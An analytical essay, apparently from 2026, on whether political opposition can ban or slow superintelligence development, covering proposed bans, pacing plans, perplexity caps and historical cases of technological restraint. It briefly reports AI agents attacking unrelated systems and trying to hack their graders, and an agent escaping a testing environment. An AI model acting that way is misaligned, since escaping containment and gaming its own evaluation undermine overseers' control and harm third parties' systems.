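People who broke or evaded the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department and the State Department would share the duty of pursuing those agreements.

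Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, though it is unlikely to pass Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares these fears without backing the bill. He praised its sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", and he wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

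### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, opposed the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, said that China wouldn't stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, so a ban would give China the lead without removing the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, that it makes no difference who wins, because a builder's good intentions don't help if nobody can control the machine. If they are right, racing is pointless, but the people of a country that stops alone still die when someone else builds the machine. They accept this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* and call for strict enforcement against holdouts. Sanders also thinks the two countries have to cooperate, and he points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated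 with Mikhail Gorbachev.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined the pause but nobody enforced it in other countries, it might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. By those figures, Castro is largely right about a country that stops alone, and the bill's domestic pause would begin without waiting for China. Casar answered critics of that pause by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it doesn't address the concern that foreign companies would catch up.

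Castro also complained that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs and cheaper goods to avoid mostly speculative dangers. Casar says he is excited about medical uses too, and that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone. Grace thought AI built for particular medical purposes might do a great deal for health and long life, perhaps more if developers switched to it from general systems. These replies don't address drugs that only a more capable general system could find, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up some benefits.

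A halt would also give governments more power. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They propose multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that continuing development would be worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This argument applies only if someone manages to align it, which they think unlikely on the current path, but it may still persuade readers who worry more about who controls AI than about losing control of it.

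Some people would prefer governments to build superintelligence together, safely, instead of banning it. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. They add that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time. So this alternative still faces the political problem of getting every country to stop.

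### Believing in the danger and stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to predicting a halt. They write that stopping "might not even be all that hard", but only if world leaders recognise the danger, and they leave open whether leaders will. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk, though they concede that it doesn't exist yet. Both groups think the later of the four steps to a halt become likely once fear is strong enough, but neither firmly predicts that it will be.

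The heads of AI companies offer mixed evidence for this view, because they warn of catastrophe but still build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They describe both men as stuck in a collective action problem, which fits Grace's game, where a player facing a rival who builds should build too unless destruction is nearly certain. A government could free its own companies from that problem by stopping them all at once. But it would then face the same problem with other governments, and a leader who accepted Amodei's odds might decide to go on building, as Amodei has.

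## The case that development will be slowed but not stopped

Dario Amodei warns of catastrophe from AI and keeps building it, but in 2026 he also began asking governments and rival companies to help slow the whole industry down. A slowdown may be about as much as political opposition can achieve. Opposition might be strong enough to bring about a slower pace, licensing (where a developer needs official approval to train or sell a model), or a cap on some measured quantity such as training compute, but too weak to stop development.

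The main reason to expect a slowdown rather than a halt is that people would lose less from it. Companies would keep their business, a leading country would keep most of its lead, and patients would still get new drugs, though somewhat later. A government that would refuse to take the four steps to halt development might take them to slow it. A slowdown can also begin without all four steps, because one company can slow down slightly on its own without losing much.

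A cap slows development if it rises every year and stops development if it never rises, whatever its sponsors call it. Anyone who expects only a slowdown is therefore assuming that the limits will loosen or that developers will get around them.

### From testing to pacing

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. This form of licensing would delay each release by the length of the tests, but it would not limit how fast a company trained its next model. Amodei left room for harsher rules if the most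 powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

The same month, in a post about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic asked for a verifiable option to slow down, which would let companies slow down together if they had to and check that the others were doing so. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a response from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, says the race can't slow down. It includes a forecast that AI able to rewrite its own code will cut the time between innovations from months to seconds. That is hard to take literally while training a frontier model takes weeks or months, but if it were even partly right, an option to slow down would help little unless someone used it early.

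In July, employees joined in. More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta wanted Washington's help building a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026).

### Amodei's plan of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than testing and asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

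He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying this misbehavior could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), each frontier company would give a team of outsiders roughly the access its employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.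 Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown can closely resemble such an agreement.

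The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

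Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which limited the destruction each country could cause but left it with a deterrent. Similarly, he argued, a country that slows from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage. But unlike a missile cap, a speed limit lets capabilities keep growing, so both sides would still reach superintelligence. Small differences may also matter more than they do with missiles, where a few more or fewer hardly matter as long as each side has enough to strike back. If the first country to reach superintelligence could disarm the others, a few weeks' lead or a few weeks of cheating might matter a great deal.

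Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. Musk also responded favourably, but President Trump rejected the call and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman says progress will remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, went a little further, writing that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop".

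### What the companies have done since

On 30 November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on three things the company wants evaluators to monitor: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power.

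An early test of outside access had mixed results. METR's evaluators saw a lot of internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgment on much of the report. That would be a problem if rival companies or foreign governments had to rely on such findings.

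Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors weren't worried by it.

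OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed testing environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also dropped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Other companies have made more general promises. On 29 September six firms signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta and xAI among them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can do all of these without slowing development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,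 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

There is little sign so far that progress has slowed. In November the length of the software tasks that AI could finish was still doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) saw "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in data that OpenAI published late that month. Much of this evidence comes from models that companies began building before September, and the effect of Anthropic's delay can't appear until its next model is released. That effect will probably be small even then, because at the current rate of doubling, six weeks without progress would leave AI able to finish tasks about three-quarters as long as it otherwise could.

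### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

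Taken literally, this proposal could halt development, because no company could go past the next limit if none could ever show adequate safeguards. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that really did come next, then

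perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

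Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But perplexity doesn't compare models with people. No one can tell from a score of 2 whether a model is a better scientist than a human, so somebody would still have to decide which score is too far above human ability.

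Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks to loss as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, after which companies use reinforcement learning. In that stage a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

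| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such word makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as an odd way of dividing text into tokens.

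His remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

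Another option is to limit the inputs to AI research rather than its outputs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies evade the limit by relabeling capabilities work as something else.

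If a cap limited training but not research, companies would keep finding better methods. Such methods already matter a great deal, given that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Larsen and colleagues warn that once the cap rose or a company broke it, capabilities might jump to nearly where they would have been without the cap. They still support a perplexity limit, because it would gain some time and people could improve the standard later.

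### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that favour the company. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, and limiting the pace of development protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) does not oppose regulation, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay.

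A rule isn't bad just because Amodei would benefit from it, and his June proposal would exempt companies that train only small models. But if Sacks is right about Amodei's motive, a slowdown would be more likely and a halt less likely, because companies that profit from mild rules will lobby for them and against anything that threatens their business.

Sacks has also remarked that AI companies need nobody's permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, as Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause show. Companies hesitate to slow down mostly because their rivals might not follow. Amodei will wait 14 days on his own but wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if every company has to do it, which roughly indicates how much competition matters to him. Rivals that agree to slow down together may well need the government's permission under competition law, though Altman has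 said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before it can address safety.

### Slower, but to the same place

People who want a halt object that a slower route to superintelligence still ends in superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposed that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of models, in which case waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would gain 360 to 540 days. These are upper limits, since other research would continue during each wait.

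Amodei is not trying to avoid superintelligence. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and because he thinks safe development is possible. If he stopped thinking so, he writes, Anthropic would stop. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. If researchers need only another year or two to solve it, pacing development would provide much of the safety of a halt with a fraction of the drawbacks, but if they need decades, it would achieve very little.

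Pacing could also make a later halt more or less likely. It could put in place what a halt would need, including evaluators inside companies, agreed measures of capability and an agency with the power to make developers wait. An agency that can lengthen a waiting period could in principle lengthen it indefinitely. But politicians who have passed a mild law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Larsen and colleagues considered a similar worry, that the perplexity limit might crowd out better measures, but thought the benefit of having a real standard to build on would most likely outweigh this.

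### Bostrom's later view

Bostrom has since turned from whether people will build superintelligence to when they should. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all eventually die if nothing changes. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. For example, if someone can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 with it if all goes well, then counting only expected years, they should accept any risk of death below 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years gives an expected 40 years. Waiting can still be better if the risk is falling quickly. On many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to move fast until AI reaches roughly human level and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm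 than good.

In 1998 Bostrom expected people to go ahead with AI development without a guarantee of safety, largely because the forces in favour might be too strong to stop. He now argues that going ahead without one may be in their interest. His calculation of expected years of life leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe, and few people make decisions by expected years alone. But the old and the sick have the most to lose from a long delay, and if many of them come to agree with him, they will be hard to recruit for a ban.

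## Technologies that were stopped and technologies that were not

People have sometimes given up technologies worth having, contrary to the belief behind many predictions that nobody can stop AI. It is less clear whether these cases apply to AI, because most of the technologies people gave up were less profitable than AI or easier to replace.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects cases of restraint, meaning decisions to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. The list includes AI, because in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year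 programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Maas estimates that his whole collection contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation.

Only some of these are victories for political opposition. Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. A few of his explanations are also open to doubt. For example, he says that electric cars, which had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, declined because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries surely contributed.

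The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. A company that drops a product because it loses money doesn't qualify. Neither would a president who stopped superintelligence for fear of being killed by it, since that is self-interest. The project's cases are therefore most relevant to leaders who don't believe AI threatens them personally but face pressure from people who think it does.

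By 2023, AI Impacts had studied three such cases in depth. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the lost value at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and $1–10 billion a year for nuclear power in some countries. The third case is vaccine challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates that using them early in the covid pandemic would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives. It lists human genetic engineering, genetically modified crops, ozone-depleting chemicals and various weapons as plausible cases it hasn't investigated.

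### Cloned and gene-edited children

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Hardly anyone wanted to clone people. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021) mentions projects by some Korean scientists, the Raelian cult and an Italian physician called Antinori. Nearly every government opposed them. So did 63 science academies, which wanted a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The academies also wanted to protect therapeutic cloning, which produces embryos for stem cells rather than for birth.

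The attempt at a treaty broke down over that distinction. Some governments would accept only a ban on all human cloning, and others refused to give up the medical research. On 8 March 2005, after four years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Singapore's delegate complained that there was still unanimity against reproductive cloning (United Nations, 2005). States had failed to ban something they all opposed because they couldn't agree about cloning for medical research. A treaty against superintelligence could easily fail in the same way, for instance if states couldn't agree on whether to restrict medical AI too.

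National laws were patchy too. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (2004) found that fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed reproductive cloning, and that the United States was not among them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* later counted about 46. Yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes this simply to very low demand. If he is right, human cloning has gone unused for thirty years with little enforcement because almost nobody wants it, so it is weak evidence about AI, which many people do want.

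Gene editing is a better test, because parents who carry a serious inherited disease have a reason to want it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had altered three embryos to try to make them immune to HIV (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). Other scientists condemned him at once, partly because they thought the method too new to use in pregnancy. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison. By June 2023 he was attempting a comeback in Beijing, according to NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023).

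The norm against heritable gene editing failed to stop He Jiankui, but he was severely punished for breaking it, and others didn't rush to follow him. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found that 96 of the 106 countries surveyed had laws, guidelines or other policies relevant to editing embryos or reproductive cells. The norm was also easier to enforce because He Jiankui announced what he had done. A gene-edited child looks like any other, so a scientist who wanted no credit might have escaped notice.

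Entrepreneurs are now openly challenging the prohibition. In August 2025, Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, the Manhattan Project, planned to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency". The company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, didn't last long. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. Making such babies was still illegal in the United States in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described the company's aim of proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a second company, Preventive, may run experiments in countries where editing is legal, which Preventive denies. If people justify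 a ban mainly by saying that a method is immature, the ban gets weaker as the method improves. The same could happen to a ban on superintelligence if its supporters say only that it isn't safe yet.

### Biological weapons

Joy cited the American decision to renounce biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969, as a precedent for giving up a dangerous technology. Nixon gave up little, since the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no body to inspect for compliance.

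The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the truth did not officially come out until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted to the programme. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for about twenty years, and other governments had suspected this but could not prove it.

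The convention still seems to have had some effect. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that no country openly has a biological weapons programme. Sandberg thinks the taboo is reducing the spread of these weapons for now, though he expects the danger to grow. It is hard to separate the taboo's effect from a lack of interest, because germs are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that releases them.

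The Soviet programme gave Moscow no obvious advantage, so the states that complied with the treaty lost little. If the hidden project were a superintelligence, they might lose everything. A treaty that one major signatory violates for twenty years can still partly succeed in controlling biological weapons, but a similar violation could make an AI treaty fail completely.

### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four countries that turned against nuclear power, although it was worth a great deal to them. Governments and utilities wanted it for cheap, steady electricity. The opposition started with local protests, such as the one that led to the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and grew into national organisations.

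The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The only reactors begun after 1978 that the country has completed are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started in 2013. New starts had stopped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident, though often blamed, can't have been the original cause. It probably helped keep construction from resuming.

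In Italy, accidents and votes mattered more. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won each with 70–80% of the vote. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and planned new reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum.

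Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, and closed its last plants in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the country's plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Opposition can evidently make a rich country give up something valuable even when the published figures suggest that doing so causes more harm than good.

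France, by contrast, expanded nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973 and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. French people also protested, and they heard the same news from Chernobyl. The difference between France and Italy is hard to explain by the technology itself, which suggests that politics can determine for decades whether a country uses nuclear power. But Italy's restraint did not stop France. Opponents of nuclear power can still get what they want in their own country, but a country that fears superintelligence needs every other country to stop as well.

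American restraint on nuclear power may also be ending. According to ITIF's *Lessons From France’s Nuclear Program* (2025), the Trump administration wants 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to meet AI's demand for electricity.

### Modified crops and damaged ozone

Companies such as Monsanto expected large profits from selling European farmers genetically modified (GM) crops that resisted insects or weedkillers. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and religious bodies opposed them. Public opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and by 1999 European governments were blocking new approvals without a formal ban. No GM crop had caused a disaster. The shift in opinion followed the outbreak of mad cow disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification but had left people distrustful of what officials told them about food.

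Approvals resumed in 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. Even so, European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and the region grows about 0.05% of the world's GM crops. Opponents mostly stopped the planting, but Europe still imports large quantities of GM soya to feed its animals. A country that banned AI development while its citizens paid for foreign AI services would be in much the same position.

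Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the strongest evidence that political opposition can stop a profitable technology. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s over the industry's objections. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 increased concern. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production substantially, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

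Phasing out CFCs was easier than halting AI would be, for two reasons. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the Montreal Protocol in the 1980s, when it was well placed to profit from the substitutes. The United States also gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, which is the reverse of Grace's arms race. An American government estimate put the protocol's benefits to the country at roughly $3.5 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its costs at $21 billion.

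The protocol also passed a test of enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, so the scientists didn't need permission to enter factories. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect AI development, because algorithms leave no trace in the air.

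### Bans that leaked

People have also continued to develop some technologies despite government restrictions. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, according to a review of legal precedents by Scher and colleagues. Sandberg thinks the controls failed because anyone could copy an algorithm and because internet commerce was growing. In 1996 Congress also cut off federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but stem-cell research continued, with private funders and individual states paying for much of it.

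Recreational drugs are widespread despite decades of policing. The laws against them did the most damage to science, by drastically reducing research into what the drugs do. Sandberg concludes from this that bans generally affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. Unlike drug dealers, most researchers work openly for employers that obey the law, and they want grants and recognition. This is encouraging for advocates of a halt to AI, whose main targets are research and commercial training.

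Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely to please the dairy industry. Sandberg puts this among the less successful bans, although it lasted longer than most of the successful ones. It shows that a well-organised lobby can keep an unpopular rule in place for decades, at least when the public has a substitute, in this case butter.

### How the cases compare

The ratings in the first four columns below are rough judgements, and reasonable people could move several of them.

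| Technology | Private profit | Military value | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | None | Low, unless someone announces a birth | Other fertility treatment, adoption | About 30 years, with no confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate | Little | Low, unless someone announces a birth | Embryo screening for many diseases | Until 2018, when He broke it; still illegal in many countries |
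| Biological weapons | Almost none | Uncertain | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Nuclear power | Large, but slow to arrive | Some, through bomb material | Very high | Coal, gas, wind, solar | 35 years without new US starts; since 1990 in Italy; never in France |
| GM crops in Europe | Large for seed companies | None | Fairly high, by testing plants | Ordinary crops | Over 25 years for most planting, though not for imports |
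| CFCs | Large at first, then falling | Little | High, by sampling the air | Good ones, often from the same firms | Since 1987, with one large known breach |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Very large | High for big training runs, low for algorithms | Narrow AI, for some purposes | None so far |

Nobody in the table gave up a technology that offered both large private profits and large military value. Cloning was restrained even though it is hard to detect, but few people wanted it. French reactors were easy to detect and went ahead because the government was keen on them. These cases suggest that demand matters more than detection, though six are too few to prove it. Every restrained technology had a substitute of some kind, and the companies that made CFCs began to support restrictions when they could sell the substitute themselves.

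Sandberg argues that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. He adds that none of the bans he looked at was watertight.

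### Where AI fits

Frontier AI currently meets the first of those conditions because it depends on enormous data centres and a centralised chip industry. But a data centre's purpose is harder to identify than a reactor's. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that anyone who starts building a nuclear plant in the United States will soon attract attention, while a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. And if better algorithms make AI cheap enough, it will come to resemble encryption. *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan for restraining AI, says that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run them.

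The public could also turn against AI, as it did against nuclear power and GM crops. The AI Impacts case studies found that social norms can strongly restrain a technology when they back up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers against the regulator's wishes would risk going out of business as well as being fined. The studies also found that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. A licensing agency for AI might do the same. No agency yet has the power to refuse approval for frontier AI, and the staff of one that did would have to resist companies much richer than the ones that built nuclear reactors.

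In other respects AI looks more like the technologies that were not stopped. Maas found that earlier projects were easier to cancel when they had long, uncertain development and no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. AI earns money at every step of its development, as Bostrom noted, while a nuclear plant earns nothing during construction.

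Geoengineering shows how much it helps opponents of a technology to start early. Scientists kept it off the research agenda for decades, until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small scientific community had been able to discourage the research because the field had few researchers and no industry. AI already has a huge research literature and many people whose careers depend on it, so AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo would still work.

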